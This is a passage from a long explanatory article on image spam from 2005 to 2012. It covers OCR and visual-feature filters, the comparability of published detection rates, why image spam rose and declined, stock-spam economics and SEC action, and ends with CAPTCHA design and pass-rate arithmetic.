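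Both groups of Cagliari researchers proposed running quick tests first and using OCR only when those were inconclusive. FuzzyOcr already worked this way to some extent. By default it skipped any email that other rules had scored above 10 points or below −5. It also stopped after 10 seconds and could store a signature of each picture it had recognised, to avoid reading the same one again. Its developer wrote that the stored signatures caught up to 40% of image spam, though this depended on spammers reusing pictures, which their randomisation was meant to prevent. The SANS volunteer set his filter to run OCR only on mail it had not already classified as spam. With this setup and another plug-in that checked only the size of the pictures, his filter missed one or two spam messages and blocked one or two real ones a day.

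Running fast tests first reduces OCR work by less than the share of spam they catch, because they don't clear legitimate emails with pictures. Suppose 1,000 emails with pictures arrive, 800 of them spam, and the fast tests catch 80% of the spam. The filter must still run OCR on the other 160 spam emails and on all 200 legitimate ones, unless it has good reason to trust the sender. That is 360 emails instead of 1,000, a 64% reduction.

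A provider with enough computers could do more. According to Google's *So much time, so little spam*, Gmail used OCR that the company's Book Search team had developed for scanning books, and its filter combined hundreds of factors to classify each email.

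## Spam filters that judge the image without reading it

A filter can often guess that an image is spam without reading the words in it. Advertisements drawn by a program differ from holiday photographs in their colours, their outlines and the way their files are built, and a computer can measure some of these features much faster than it can run OCR. Between 2005 and 2008, several research groups built filters that used such features.

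### Properties that spam images share

Most spam images were full of text, so Aradhye, Myers and Herson (2005) wrote a program that located the areas of a picture containing text, without trying to identify the letters. According to a later review, *Visual Feature-Based Image Spam Filters* (2017), the program calculated what share of the picture those areas covered and how many pixels had a strong colour. It counted a pixel if the largest of its red, green and blue values exceeded the smallest by more than 50, so pure red (255, 0, 0) would count but grey (120, 125, 118) would not. The researchers also tested the method on outgoing mail, because someone could leak a company's source code as a screenshot to get past software that monitored the text of emails.

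Byun, Lee and colleagues, in *A Discriminative Classifier Learning Approach to Image Modeling and Spam Image Identification*, used conspicuous colour as a sign of spam. Spammers liked pure colours set against black or white because an advertisement has to catch the eye. The researchers measured how far an image's main colours lay from white, black and full saturation, so a low score meant a conspicuous image. About half of their spam images scored below 0.13, and over 97% of the legitimate ones scored above it. A spammer could switch to pastel shades, but then fewer recipients might notice the advertisement.

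Dredze, Gevaryahu and Elias-Bachrach (2007), in *Learning Fast Classifiers for Image Spam*, were more concerned with speed. They described each image by properties such as file format, file size, width and height, average colour, edges and metadata (information the file carries about itself). A classifier then learned from labelled examples which properties pointed to spam. Finding an image's file format is much faster than finding its edges, so the researchers had to choose which properties were worth the time.

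To choose, they started from mutual information, a standard measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

Here X is the property, Y is whether the image is spam, and the sum runs over every combination of the two. Suppose half of all images are spam, and half of the spam images but none of the legitimate ones contain a comment left by a certain drawing program. The comment carries 0.31 bits of information, out of a maximum of 1 bit. A comment equally common in spam and legitimate images would carry none.

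Their selection score also accounted for how long each property took to extract. Suppose a measurement of edges carries 0.35 bits and takes 100 milliseconds, while the comment carries 0.31 bits and takes 1 millisecond. If the score is the information gained per millisecond, the simplest way to combine the two, the edges score 0.0035 and the comment scores 0.31.

Using these properties, the researchers correctly classified over 90% of images from real mail, and up to 99% in the best case. When they chose properties for speed as well as information, the classifier was still accurate but ran in a small fraction of the time. A mail provider that received ten million pictures a day would need about 116 processors running constantly if each picture took one second to classify, but only one or two if each took a hundredth of a second. The researchers also proposed extracting each property only when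 the classifier needed it, so that it would not measure the edges of an image it could classify from the file format.

Metadata suited this kind of selection well. A program can read it quickly from the start of the file without decoding the picture. It also helped distinguish spam, because spammers produced millions of images with a few programs, and those programs wrote different file headers from the cameras and editing software that made most legitimate pictures. Metadata also provided many properties to choose from. *Detecting Image Spam using Visual Features and Near Duplicate Detection* (Mehta, Nangia and colleagues, 2008) lists properties totalling 7,674, of which 7,195 came from metadata.

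Metadata is a weak basis for filtering because the recipient never sees it. A spammer can copy a camera's header into the file without risking the loss of readers that distorted lettering can cause. Mehta and colleagues made this objection to the whole set of properties, which they thought spammers could easily modify.

Their own classifier relied on how the picture looked. They shrank every image to 100 by 100 pixels, which removes most speckles and makes small shifts unimportant, then measured its colours, texture and shapes. Photographs tend to have smooth changes of colour, while drawn advertisements have sharp edges and flat areas. On spam from the public SpamArchive collection, the classifier was almost 98% accurate, over 6 percentage points better than Dredze's group had reported. The two methods did about equally well on the personal spam that Dredze's group had collected. Mehta and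 colleagues expected spammers to respond by adding more photographic content to their images.

### Recognising copies of known spam

A spammer who changed all these properties would still want to send the same advertisement to a great many people. Wang and colleagues used this. Their system didn't need to know what spam looked like in general, because it only looked for pictures that closely resembled spam the filter had already caught:

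1. Ordinary tests catch some copies of an advertisement. These tests include checks on the sender, reports from users, and dummy email accounts that exist only to attract spam.
2. The program describes each caught picture by a list of numbers and stores the list.
3. It compares the list with those of 100,000 legitimate images and finds the most similar one. The distance to that image becomes the threshold for this piece of spam.
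4. When a new picture arrives, the program flags it as a copy if it is closer to the known spam than the threshold.

The thresholds came from legitimate images because the researchers expected those to look much the same from year to year, while spam kept changing.

The simplest of their three descriptions was a colour histogram. The program divides the possible values of red, green and blue into four ranges each, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 groups of colours, and records the share of the picture's dots in each group. The distance between two pictures X and Y is the sum of the differences, known as the L1 distance:

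d(X, Y) = |X₁ − Y₁| + |X₂ − Y₂| + … + |X₆₄ − Y₆₄|

An invented example with four colours instead of 64 shows how this works.

| Picture | White | Blue | Red | Black | Distance from known spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known spam | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Most similar legitimate image | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Copy with black speckles | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Copy with the blue letters turned black | 0.70 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

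With a threshold of 0.30, the filter catches the speckled copy but misses the recoloured one. Moving the text across a plain background would leave the distance at zero, because a histogram does not record where the pixels are.

To cover such gaps, the researchers added two more filters. One used a Haar wavelet transform to reduce the picture to 16 numbers describing its coarse pattern of light and dark. The other counted the edges running in each direction, in steps of ten degrees. These counts change little when the spammer changes the colours. The researchers combined the three filters in three ways. Under the AND rule all of them had to flag a picture, under OR one was enough, and under VOTE a set number had to agree, which with three filters means two.

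To test the system, the researchers gave it one marked image from a batch of spam and checked whether it found the others. They also ran it on 10 million photographs from Flickr, a photo-sharing website.

| Filter or rule | Spam caught | Photographs wrongly flagged, out of 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Colour histogram | 84.7% | 8,655 |
| Wavelet | 82.3% | 2,393 |
| Edge directions | 81.6% | 6,360 |
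| AND | 63.6% | 0 |
| OR | 96.1% | 17,336 |
| VOTE | 88.9% | 72 |

VOTE caught more spam than any single filter and made far fewer mistakes, with a false-positive rate of 0.00072%. This works because the filters measure different things, and a photograph with the same colours as an advertisement is unlikely to have the same layout or edges as well.

The detection rates depended heavily on how the spammer had varied the copies.

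| What the spammer varied | Images | Colour histogram | Wavelet | Edge directions | VOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 276 | 99.1% | 92.3% | 88.2% | 96.4% |
| Position and dots | 185 | 97.4% | 85.9% | 89.1% | 97.4% |
| Position, dots and font size | 100 | 97.7% | 88.6% | 89.8% | 97.7% |
| Position and colour of background lines | 76 | 92.8% | 56.5% | 94.2% | 91.3% |
| Size, with fuzzy text | 36 | 96.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
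| Position, colour of lines and letters, and font | 240 | 42.8% | 69.2% | 62.2% | 63.7% |
| Position, wording and letter colour | 6 | 0% | 60% | 80% | 40% |

Most of the images VOTE missed were among the 240 in which spammers changed both the colours and the font. These changes don't make an advertisement hard to read, so the need to stay readable didn't stop spammers from using them more widely. Images in which spammers also changed the wording seem to have evaded VOTE even more often, but there were only six, too few to be sure.

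The three filters together took less than 50 milliseconds per picture on a 3 GHz Pentium 4. Each description of a known spam image, with its thresholds, took up 476 bytes, so mail servers could easily have shared these descriptions, much as the Distributed Checksum Clearinghouse let sites share signatures.

These results depend on the other tests first catching one copy of each new advertisement, and a spammer who sends a small batch quickly may finish before that happens. The false-positive rate would also probably rise in use, because each known spam image adds another region in which a legitimate picture could fall. The test used 178 batches, but the researchers assumed a database of 10,000 known spam images when they measured the system's speed. If false positives grew in proportion, the rate at that size would be about 0.04%. The system could limit the increase by deleting old entries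 that no longer caught anything.

Cosoi described a similar filter at BitDefender, which compared colour histograms but counted slightly different colours as a match. He reported that it detected 98.7% of a few million spam images, and that nearly all the rest were files too damaged to produce a histogram. He also gave a false-positive rate of 0.03%, but the test he described used a collection of spam, so it isn't clear which legitimate images the filter could have blocked. He acknowledged that a histogram contains no information about a picture's subject. Skin, for example, has the same colours in a pornographic picture and a holiday snapshot.

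Mehta and colleagues also tried to recognise templates. They shrank each picture, summarised it as four overlapping patches of colour and texture, and grouped the pictures with the most similar summaries. On the images Wang's group had sorted into 178 batches, their program found 140 groups and put 24% of the images in the wrong group. Some of these errors were harmless, since sorting by hand had also reduced the number of batches to fewer than 150. Mehta's group didn't expect the method to do well on unfamiliar images, and early experiments with them gave weak results. They thought it would suit a system in which users reported spam and every mail server received the new patterns, as anti-virus programs do.

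### Treating distortion as evidence

Neither kind of filter used the fact that the text had been deliberately made hard for a machine to read. The University of Cagliari group that had tested OCR on spam images thought this was a clue. Roli and colleagues compared it to the way people sometimes notice an intruder because his camouflage looks suspicious. They proposed looking for the "noise", the clutter the spammer had added, instead of the message.

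In *Image Spam Filtering Using Visual Information*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2007) reduced the image to pure black and white, as OCR does, then looked for two kinds of damage that made OCR fail: broken or merged characters, and noise that interfered with the characters.

A spam filter can look for signs of disguised text in an image without identifying any letters. Printed clearly, the word "stock" consists of five separate patches of ink of roughly similar size. If a spammer draws a thin line in the background colour across the word, the letters break into ten or more small pieces. If the letters touch, the filter finds one patch several times wider than it is tall. Speckles and coloured polygons leave patches that are too small or too large to be letters, and some of them overlap the text.

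This method could work well alongside OCR. OCR could find keywords in clear text, including in phishing emails that a distortion detector would miss, while the detector could catch text distorted enough to defeat OCR. A spammer could still distort the text just enough to hide the keywords from OCR without triggering the detector. Animations that build up a clear picture from several frames also show no damage once the filter has merged them.

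The harder problem is that damaged text doesn't prove the sender was trying to evade the filter. A scanned fax has broken letters, strong compression leaves specks around text, and a logo may have letters that touch on purpose. A photograph reduced to black and white is full of irregular patches, so the program has to check whether the picture contains text before it can judge whether the text is damaged. The detector therefore roughly measures how badly OCR would do on the image, and the filter has to infer why.

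The early evidence for this approach was thin. The Cagliari researchers called their results preliminary both in that paper and in *Image Spam Filtering by Content Obscuring Detection* (2007), which tested the idea on spam they had collected themselves. The same group (Fumera, Roli and colleagues, 2008) later used the measurements to train a classifier to separate spam from legitimate images, and reported that this worked better than using general image properties. Their test included legitimate images from real email. Gargiulo and Sansone's results in Naples support the same conclusion.

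### Why the published results are hard to compare

Most of the published results for these filters lie between 80% and 99%, but ranking the filters by these numbers would be a mistake.

| Filter | Legitimate images in the test | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Aradhye and colleagues | Photos, baby pictures, graphics and screenshots, each tested separately | About 85% of spam caught, about 15% false positives |
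| Wu and colleagues | Not stated in Wang's summary | About 81% caught, about 1% false positives |
| Byun and colleagues | Stock photographs and Google image searches | 81.5% caught, 5.6% false positives |
| Dredze and colleagues | The researchers' personal mail | Over 90% accuracy, up to 99% |
| Mehta and colleagues | Photographs, logos, wallpapers, emoticons and some of Dredze's mail | Almost 98% accuracy |
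| Wang and colleagues, VOTE | Photographs from Flickr | 88.9% caught, 0.00072% false positives |

The first two results come from Wang and colleagues' summary, and the 2017 review gives about 80% for Aradhye's method. In *Using visual features for anti spam filtering* (2005), Wu, Cheng and colleagues also used the text in the email body, so their result isn't for images alone. Wang's 88.9% depends on the filter having already seen a copy of each advertisement, while the other classifiers judged images they hadn't seen.

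Accuracy also differs from the detection rate because it counts both missed spam and blocked legitimate images. Mehta and colleagues had 10,623 usable spam images from SpamArchive and 5,373 legitimate ones. An accuracy of 98% on a set like that means about 320 mistakes. Depending on how many of those mistakes were missed spam, the filter could block anywhere from none to 6% of the legitimate images.

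The choice of legitimate images probably affects test results most, and Mehta and colleagues acknowledged that it could have a big effect. Photographs are easy to tell from drawn advertisements, but companies also send newsletters, charts, screenshots and banners, which can look a lot like spam. Aradhye's group tested several kinds of legitimate images separately, but Wang's tested only photographs. Real examples were hard to get because people don't want to publish their mail. Dredze's group could release only part of their legitimate images for this reason, and the Enron collection had no attachments.

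The spam also varied. Aradhye and Wu published in 2005, before most of the tricks of 2006. Mehta and colleagues left out 2,998 of the 13,621 SpamArchive files because image software couldn't read them. They attributed this to deliberate manipulation by spammers. A classifier that has to decode a picture can't judge such a file, so a filter needs a separate rule for it, such as FuzzyOcr's, which adds points for corrupted GIFs.

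*A survey and experimental evaluation of image spam filtering techniques* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2011) sorts the published methods into categories and compares some of them experimentally on publicly available collections of real images. Testing the methods on the same data removes the differences caused by each group choosing its own, but it can't show how a spammer would respond to a filter in use.

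### What a 1% error rate means for email

Wang and colleagues thought even a 1% false-positive rate made earlier classifiers impractical. At that rate, a mail provider that handles 200,000 legitimate emails with pictures a day would block 2,000 of them. At the rate they measured for VOTE, it would block one or two, if VOTE misclassified pictures in real mail as rarely as it did photographs from Flickr.

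How many blocked emails are real also depends on the base rate, the share of spam in the mail that reaches the image check. Suppose a classifier catches 81% of spam, wrongly flags 1% of real emails, and checks 10,000 emails with pictures. If 8,000 of them are spam, the filter blocks 6,480 spam emails and 20 real ones, so about one blocked email in 325 is real.

But a filter that runs its fast tests first sends the image check mostly mail that those tests didn't catch. Suppose only 500 of the 10,000 are spam:

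- Spam blocked: 0.81 × 500 = 405
- Real emails blocked: 0.01 × 9,500 = 95

Now 95 of the 500 blocked messages are real, almost one in five, although the classifier is exactly the same. By Graham's estimate that a lost email is ten times as bad as a spam received, the 95 lost emails do as much harm as 950 spam messages, and the classifier has stopped only 405. Using it makes things worse. If s is the share of spam, the benefit equals the harm when

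0.81 × s = 10 × 0.01 × (1 − s)

which gives s of about 0.11. Below 11% spam, the provider would do better to switch the classifier off.

A provider can still use such a classifier without letting it block mail by itself. In SpamAssassin, for example, a rule based on how the picture looks could add 2 points to an email's score, which would send the email to the spam folder only if other rules added at least 3 more. A family photograph from a known address would then usually get through even if the classifier mistook it for spam.

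## Why image spam rose and then declined

Image spam grew from about a tenth of all spam to about half in little more than a year, then lost most of that share in six months. Nearly all the figures come from companies that sold spam filters. Each counted the spam in its own traffic, so their figures differ, but they agree on whether the share was rising or falling.

### The figures

In December 2006, Cosoi put image spam at 30–40% of all spam, up from about 10% a year earlier. He thought spammers had noticed how badly most filters handled it.

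Symantec published the most detailed record of the decline in image spam. Its monthly report, *The State of Spam* (2007), gives most of the figures up to June, and *Spam and the Housing Bust* (Prince, 2007) gives those for May, August and September.

| 2007 | Image spam as a share of all spam | Events |
|---|---|---|
| January | Nearly 52% | Peak |
| March | 37% | US regulator halts trading in 35 companies promoted by spam |
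| April | 27% | |
| May | 16% | |
| June | 14.5% | First spam with the picture inside a PDF file |
| August | 10% | PDF spam peaks, then almost disappears |
| September | 7% | |

Commtouch, another security company, recorded a lower peak. *Image Spammers Utilize PDF* (Prince, 2007) gives Commtouch's figures as 30% for the first quarter of 2007 and under 15% for the second. Computerworld's *PDF spam ready to take replace declining image spam* reports that Secure Computing still measured 38% at the beginning of July, more than twice Symantec's figure for June, but then saw the share halve within weeks.

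The figures differ partly because spammers sent images in waves, which made the percentages swing widely, as researchers at several companies told SC Magazine (2007). The companies also defined image spam differently. MessageLabs counted PDFs as image spam, while Symantec reported a separate figure for them. Symantec also saw spammers upload pictures to ordinary image-hosting sites and send only a link, so its figures may have fallen partly because the pictures were no longer in the emails.

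IBM's figures show image spam above 40% at the end of 2006 and just over 30% in the first half of 2007, as Dr. Dobb's reported. A later IBM report put the peak at around 50% in the first quarter of 2007 and the share in the second quarter of 2008 at nearly zero, according to ITBusiness.ca.

### How a picture made money

Much of this spam promoted penny stocks, which are very cheap shares that few people trade. The spammer bought the shares beforehand and sold them when recipients started to buy. Purdue News reported in 2006 that about 15% of spam, or 100 million messages a week, promoted shares. The number of messages looks far too low, since the security company IronPort said that spammers sent a single share newsletter more than 5 billion times in a few days the following summer.

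In *Spam Works*, Frieder and Zittrain compared stock spam with share prices. For the more heavily promoted shares, a spammer who bought the day before the emails started and sold on the day they peaked would have earned 4.29% on average, before transaction costs. A recipient who bought on the peak day and sold two days after the emails stopped would have lost close to 5.5%, before brokerage fees.

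Some campaigns did much better than the average. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2007) gives the example of Apparel Manufacturing Associates. On Friday 15 December 2006, investors traded 3,500 of its shares at 6 cents. After a weekend of spam, they traded 484,568 shares on Monday, and the price passed 19 cents. It reached 45 cents two days later but had fallen to 10 cents by 27 December.

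At 19 cents, Monday's trading came to about $92,000. If each buyer spent $1,000, fewer than a hundred people would account for all of it, out of everyone who received the emails. A rough formula shows what a spammer depended on:

buyers = copies sent × share delivered × share read × share of readers who buy

Suppose a spammer promoting a stock sends 30 million emails, filters let through 5% of them, one recipient in a hundred reads the message, and one reader in a hundred buys. That makes 150 buyers. Putting the text in images raised the percentage delivered, and infected home computers made it cheap to send more copies. Anything that reduced one of these numbers, or made the stock harder to sell, could have led spammers to switch methods.

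### The PDF episode

In June 2007 spammers began to attach PDF files, which many companies use to send documents. Symantec saw two kinds. One looked like a professional stock newsletter, with clean text and none of the usual speckles. The other contained an ordinary image-spam picture, and spammers sent it to over 30 million people between 17 and 27 June.

The trick worked because filters sorted attachments by file type. Andrew Graydon of BorderWare told Prince that a typical filter sent text files to a scanner that looked for words and image files to a different scanner. A PDF can contain both text and images, so neither scanner suited it.

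Liston (2007), in *Recent change in Stock-Spam Tactics (PDF and excel)*, observed that spammers first put plain text in PDFs and then switched to images, presumably because filters could extract the text. They made this switch within about a month, as they had done earlier in ordinary email.

Secure Computing put PDF spam at about 4% of all spam in early July. Computerworld's *PDF spam levels plummet* reports that the security company Sophos measured a peak of nearly 30% on 7 August, during a huge campaign promoting shares in Prime Time Group. Symantec estimated the peak at nearly 20%. By the end of August, both Sophos and Symantec put it below 1%.

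Sophos thought people had not opened the files. Ron O'Brien, one of its analysts, told SC Magazine that anyone with an outdated PDF reader would get a pop-up with several options and close it. His colleague Graham Cluley added that the program was slow to load, whereas a message in the email itself appeared at once in the preview pane. Their explanation is plausible, but neither had a count of how many people opened the files, and O'Brien introduced his part of it with "I think".

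Liston had also expected PDFs to put people off, but on 22 July he looked up the shares promoted in the few PDFs left in his mailbox and found that their prices had moved about as much as those of shares promoted by text or image spam. He called the sample small. A few buyers can also move the price of a thinly traded share, so prices could have moved this much even if most recipients ignored the files. People may also have learned to ignore them after he checked.

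The fall from nearly 30% to under 1% probably exaggerates how quickly spammers lost interest in PDFs. The Prime Time Group campaign lasted most of a week, and PDFs' share would have dropped when it ended even if spammers had been pleased with the results. But they did not bring PDFs back in large numbers that month, and some went back to sending a few lines of plain text urging people to buy a stock.

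### Better filters

Commtouch and Secure Computing both said improved filters were one reason image spam declined. Both companies sold filters, so their claims are weak evidence on their own. A consultant quoted by Computerworld also credited filters, along with blacklists of senders.

The spammers' move to PDFs is better evidence that picture attachments were no longer reaching inboxes easily. Rebecca Herson of Commtouch said that the PDFs often held the same randomised pictures as before, with the same font tricks and background noise. Putting a picture in a PDF makes it harder for the recipient to see, and the main advantage is that a filter may miss it.

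The timing also fits the idea that better filters caused the decline. Filters with OCR or image comparison came into use during 2006, and the share of image spam fell from January 2007, as those tools spread and improved. But nobody seems to have published monthly figures for how much image spam a widely used filter let through, so this explanation remains an inference.

Kris Lamb of IBM, quoted in Dr. Dobb's, instead attributed the decline in the first half of 2007 to spammers' adoption of PDF and Excel files. But by Symantec's figures, image spam had already lost more than two-thirds of its peak share when the first PDF spam arrived in June, so PDFs can't have caused the decline before then. They could have contributed to the decline over the summer.

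### Action against stock fraud

On 8 March 2007 the SEC's "Operation Spamalot" suspended trading for ten business days in 35 companies that spammers had promoted. Afterwards, brokers could not quote the shares until they had complied with a rule on checking information about the company.

Thomsen (2007), then the SEC's director of enforcement, said in *Remarks at "Operation Spamalot" Press Conference* that the trading suspension would make it harder for spammers to sell their stock to the public. A spammer who had bought shares before the suspension couldn't sell them while it lasted, and might find few buyers afterwards. Varma, in *SEC wants to hurt stock spammers*, argued that the real purpose was to inflict heavy losses on spammers, although most of the SEC's press release was about protecting investors.

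Secure Computing had tracked about 600 shares promoted by spam in the previous year, and its vice-president Paul Henry said the 35 suspended ones were the most heavily spammed, according to Computerwoche's *SEC suspends trading of 35 firms tied to spam*. But that left over 560 others, and spammers could still choose new ones. In *Remarks at Press Conference on ‘Operation Spamalot’*, SEC chairman Cox (2007) acknowledged that the agency hadn't charged anyone and said he expected the suspensions to make spammers "think twice".

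Herson counted the attention to stock scams among the reasons for the decline, but the SEC can't have started it if Symantec was right that image spam peaked in January. Image spam's share kept falling after March, so the SEC's suspensions may have helped. A stronger objection is that spammers kept promoting stocks, which is hard to explain if the SEC had frightened them away. The PDFs of June and July mostly promoted stocks, and some security companies called the Prime Time Group campaign in August the largest in the history of spam. One early PDF newsletter promoted a German company, and an American suspension wouldn't have stopped people trading its stock in Germany, but there is no evidence that the spammers chose it for this reason.

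### The size of the emails

Bandwidth probably doesn't explain why image spam shrank in 2007. A picture takes up more space than a few lines of text, so a spammer with limited capacity can send fewer copies, but this was also true in 2006, when image spam was growing. Stewart's estimate for the SpamThru network also suggests that capacity wasn't scarce. At one message every five seconds, a 20-kilobyte email needs an upload speed of only 32 kilobits per second, and most home broadband connections could manage several times that. Spammers trying to save bandwidth would also have had little reason to put the same pictures into PDFs.

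The best evidence that size mattered comes from late 2008. On 11 November, McColo, a Californian company that hosted the machines controlling many networks of infected computers, went offline. IBM's *X-Force 2008 Trend & Risk Report* records that spam fell to about a quarter of its previous volume. Within days spammers stopped sending images and used more plain text and links. IBM suggested that they wanted to send as many messages as possible with their remaining capacity, or that organising elaborate images and layouts had become too much work. Either reason would explain why spammers dropped images during the shortage, but image spam was already rare by then, nearly two years after its peak.

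### The missing link

Unlike stock spammers, people selling medicines or watches wanted recipients to reach a website in one click, but an address inside a picture couldn't be clicked.

Links then became harder to block. IBM found that in mid-2006 more than half of the web addresses in spam stayed in use for over a month, while at the end of 2008 more than 97% lasted a week or less. Blacklists are less useful when addresses change before they can be listed. Spammers also used pages on well-known services such as Blogspot, which filters could not block outright without also blocking legitimate mail. An email with a link and a sentence or two was easier to make than an image and, unlike an image, let the reader buy at once.

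IBM's figures show this kind of spam rising as image spam fell, which is compatible with the explanation but doesn't show which change caused the other. Spammers may have preferred links because links worked better, or gone back to them because filters had started to catch their images. Doug Bowers of Symantec told Prince that how long a method lasted generally depended on the effort needed to get past filters, which is consistent with both possibilities.

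### The return in 2011

Image spam came back briefly. IBM (2012) reported that it had made up less than 1% of spam on most days for two years before its share jumped at the end of November 2011. The wave lasted until the end of March 2012, and image spam at times exceeded 8% of all spam.

In most of these emails, the image was only the logo of a real company or organisation, included to make the recipient trust the message. The message itself was typed text, all of which the filter could read. It said, for example, that a transaction had failed and the recipient should click on a link for details. The link led to malware. A few emails still put the whole advertisement in the picture.

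The average spam email also grew during this period, from about three or four kilobytes to more than ten by mid-June 2012, after the images had largely gone. Much of the extra size was text copied from legitimate websites, which spammers hid in the email to confuse filters. IBM thought that faster internet connections had made spammers care less about bandwidth, and that spammers now cared more about getting fewer emails past the filter than about sending as many as possible.

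## How CAPTCHAs made reading a security test

While mail providers struggled with text that OCR could not read, websites were using such text to keep programs out. The search engine AltaVista began using it in the late 1990s because programs were submitting web addresses in bulk. *CAPTCHA* (von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, 2003) describes a similar problem with online polls. In November 1999 the technology site Slashdot asked its readers to name the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon wrote a program that voted for their university thousands of times, and the next day students at MIT wrote one too. MIT won with 21,156 votes, 124 more than Carnegie Mellon, and no other school reached 1,000.

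Free email services were a more valuable target, since programs could open thousands of accounts a minute and spammers could send from them. Yahoo therefore made each new user read a distorted word and type it in. The website writes the distorted text, the visitor is meant to read it, and only a correct answer lets the visitor through. Spammers were among those the test was supposed to stop, and they later used the same distortions to get past filters.

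### The founding argument

Von Ahn and colleagues define a CAPTCHA as a program that can generate and grade tests that most people pass and current programs fail. The need to generate tests automatically rules out many ideas, such as asking visitors whether a paragraph makes sense, because programs of the time could not write sensible paragraphs. A website could take paragraphs from a secret book, but an attacker who got hold of the book would pass without any skill at reading. Von Ahn and colleagues therefore require the program's code to be public, so that only its random choices are secret. Distorted text meets both conditions because the program picks a word before drawing the picture and so already has the answer.

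They saw no way to prove that a program cannot pass a test that people can pass, since on a mechanistic view the human brain is itself a program that passes. Cryptographers have a similar difficulty. Nobody has proved that large numbers are hard to factor, but many encryption systems rely on it because experts have tried and failed to find a fast method. Von Ahn and colleagues proposed to rely on unsolved problems in artificial intelligence in the same way. Their formal definition has three numbers:

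- At least a share α of people must pass with a probability above β.
- Anyone who has a program that passes with a probability above η must be able to use it to solve a hard AI problem.

For example, if α = 0.95, β = 0.9 and η = 0.01, at least 95% of people would pass more than 90% of the time, and any program that passed more than 1% of the time could be used to solve the problem. A problem counts as hard if no current program solves it and AI researchers agree that it would be difficult to write one that does.

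Von Ahn and colleagues called this a win-win situation. Either the CAPTCHA works and websites can tell people from programs, or somebody breaks it and solves a useful AI problem.

### Weak points in the argument

The hardness of these problems is a matter of expert opinion, and von Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that many AI researchers expected all of them to be solved eventually. They argue that a CAPTCHA doesn't have to last. An encrypted letter may have to stay secret for decades, but a visitor has to answer a CAPTCHA within a short time, so a program written next year can't affect this year's sign-ups. The website can then switch to a different problem. This argument holds as long as the website finds out that someone has broken its test. A spammer with a working program has every reason to keep it secret, and then the public doesn't get the solution to the AI problem either.

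The AI problem can also be much narrower than it sounds. In the proof that covers tests like Yahoo's, the problem is to read words from a particular set of pictures under a particular set of distortions, and a program that solves it may be unable to read anything else. Yahoo's first test, EZ-Gimpy, used only 561 English words, so a program that guessed at random would be right about 0.18% of the time. In *Breaking a Visual CAPTCHA*, Mori and Malik reported that their program identified the word 92% of the time. They considered the program real progress in text recognition, which gives the win-win argument some support.

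*CAPTCHAs*, a 2010 study of tests on German websites by Baecher, Fischlin and colleagues, gives less support to the idea that breaking a CAPTCHA requires solving an open problem. The letters were always the darkest thing in the picture, so the researchers removed everything lighter. One bank had drawn a grid over its text, but always in the same place. They erased the grid and passed the rest to Tesseract, the free OCR program, which solved 87% of the pictures. On two government sites, a simple method of comparing shapes solved 68% and 70%.

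CAPTCHAs also have no equivalent of key length. A cryptographer who fears that someone can factor 1,024-bit numbers can switch to 2,048 bits. Von Ahn and colleagues suggest repeating the test instead, since a program that passes one test 10% of the time will pass two in a row only 1% of the time. Repetition also makes people fail more often, so the website has to allow some mistakes. If people pass a single test 90% of the time and programs pass 10% of the time, a website that required five correct answers out of six would admit people 88.6% of the time and programs 0.0055% of the time. But most people won't solve six puzzles to open an email account, and repetition doesn't help once programs read as well as people.

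### How often a program may pass

Researchers at Microsoft, whose Hotmail service was a target for spammers, quantified the requirements. Chellapilla and Simard (2004) wrote in *Using Machine Learning to Break Visual Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)* that people should pass more than 80% of the time and programs less than 0.01%. "Human interaction proof" was an early name for a CAPTCHA. Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues (2005) raised the target for people to nearly 90% in *Building Segmentation Based Human-Friendly Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)*. They also wanted a website to be able to make millions of different pictures a day. This was the easiest requirement to meet, because an ordinary processor could draw over 300 eight-character pictures a second, or about 26 million a day.

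The figure of one in 10,000 comes from comparing the cost of running a program with the cost of hiring people. If a person charges one cent to solve a CAPTCHA and each automatic attempt costs a ten-thousandth of a cent, a program that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts costs as much per success as the person does. Making the test harder for programs would then gain the website little, because the attacker would hire people.

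For the same reason, a perfect CAPTCHA would not have stopped spam. Chellapilla and colleagues estimated that a single test at sign-up added at most 0.002 cents to the cost of each message, while a message was worth at least 0.0025 cents to the spammer and often five or ten times that. They suggested elsewhere that email services could require more tests as an account sent more mail.

Other researchers used looser standards. According to Baecher and colleagues, the developers of reCAPTCHA, a widely used service, considered a test broken if programs solved more than 5% of the puzzles. Bursztein, Martin and Mitchell (2011) thought the Microsoft target too ambitious, partly because random guesses can succeed, and set the limit at 1% in *Text-based CAPTCHA Strengths and Weaknesses*. A program that solves 2% of the puzzles has broken the test by the Microsoft and 1% standards, but not by reCAPTCHA's.

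### The arithmetic of a whole string

A visitor has to get every character right. If a program reads each character correctly with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of reading a string of n characters is

pⁿ

| Accuracy per character | Whole string of 5 | Whole string of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 92% |
| 95% | 77% | 66% |
| 90% | 59% | 43% |
| 80% | 33% | 17% |
| 56% | 5.5% | 1% |
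| 32% | 0.3% | 0.01% |

On an eight-character CAPTCHA, a program that misreads almost half of the characters still passes about 1% of the time. People must read 98.7% of the characters correctly to pass 90% of the time.

Longer strings are harder for programs, but also for people. If a program reads 90% of characters correctly and people read 99%, a website needs strings of 88 characters to limit the program to solving 0.01% of CAPTCHAs. People would get strings of that length right only 41% of the time.

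A CAPTCHA that a program solves only 1% of the time can still be insecure, because the program can easily try again and needs only 100 attempts on average for each success. Bursztein and colleagues say web services usually limit the number of attempts from each internet address, but spammers had many addresses. The SpamThru network alone had 73,000 infected computers. If each of them tried three times a day, they would make 219,000 attempts, enough to create about 2,190 new accounts a day at a 1% success rate, or about 22 at 0.01%.

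An attacker can also choose which pictures to answer, so Bursztein and colleagues separate coverage, the share of pictures a program attempts, from precision, the share of its answers that are correct. A program that can read only one picture in fifty can have a precision far above 2% if it identifies the easy pictures and requests a new one whenever it is unsure.

### Six schemes broken

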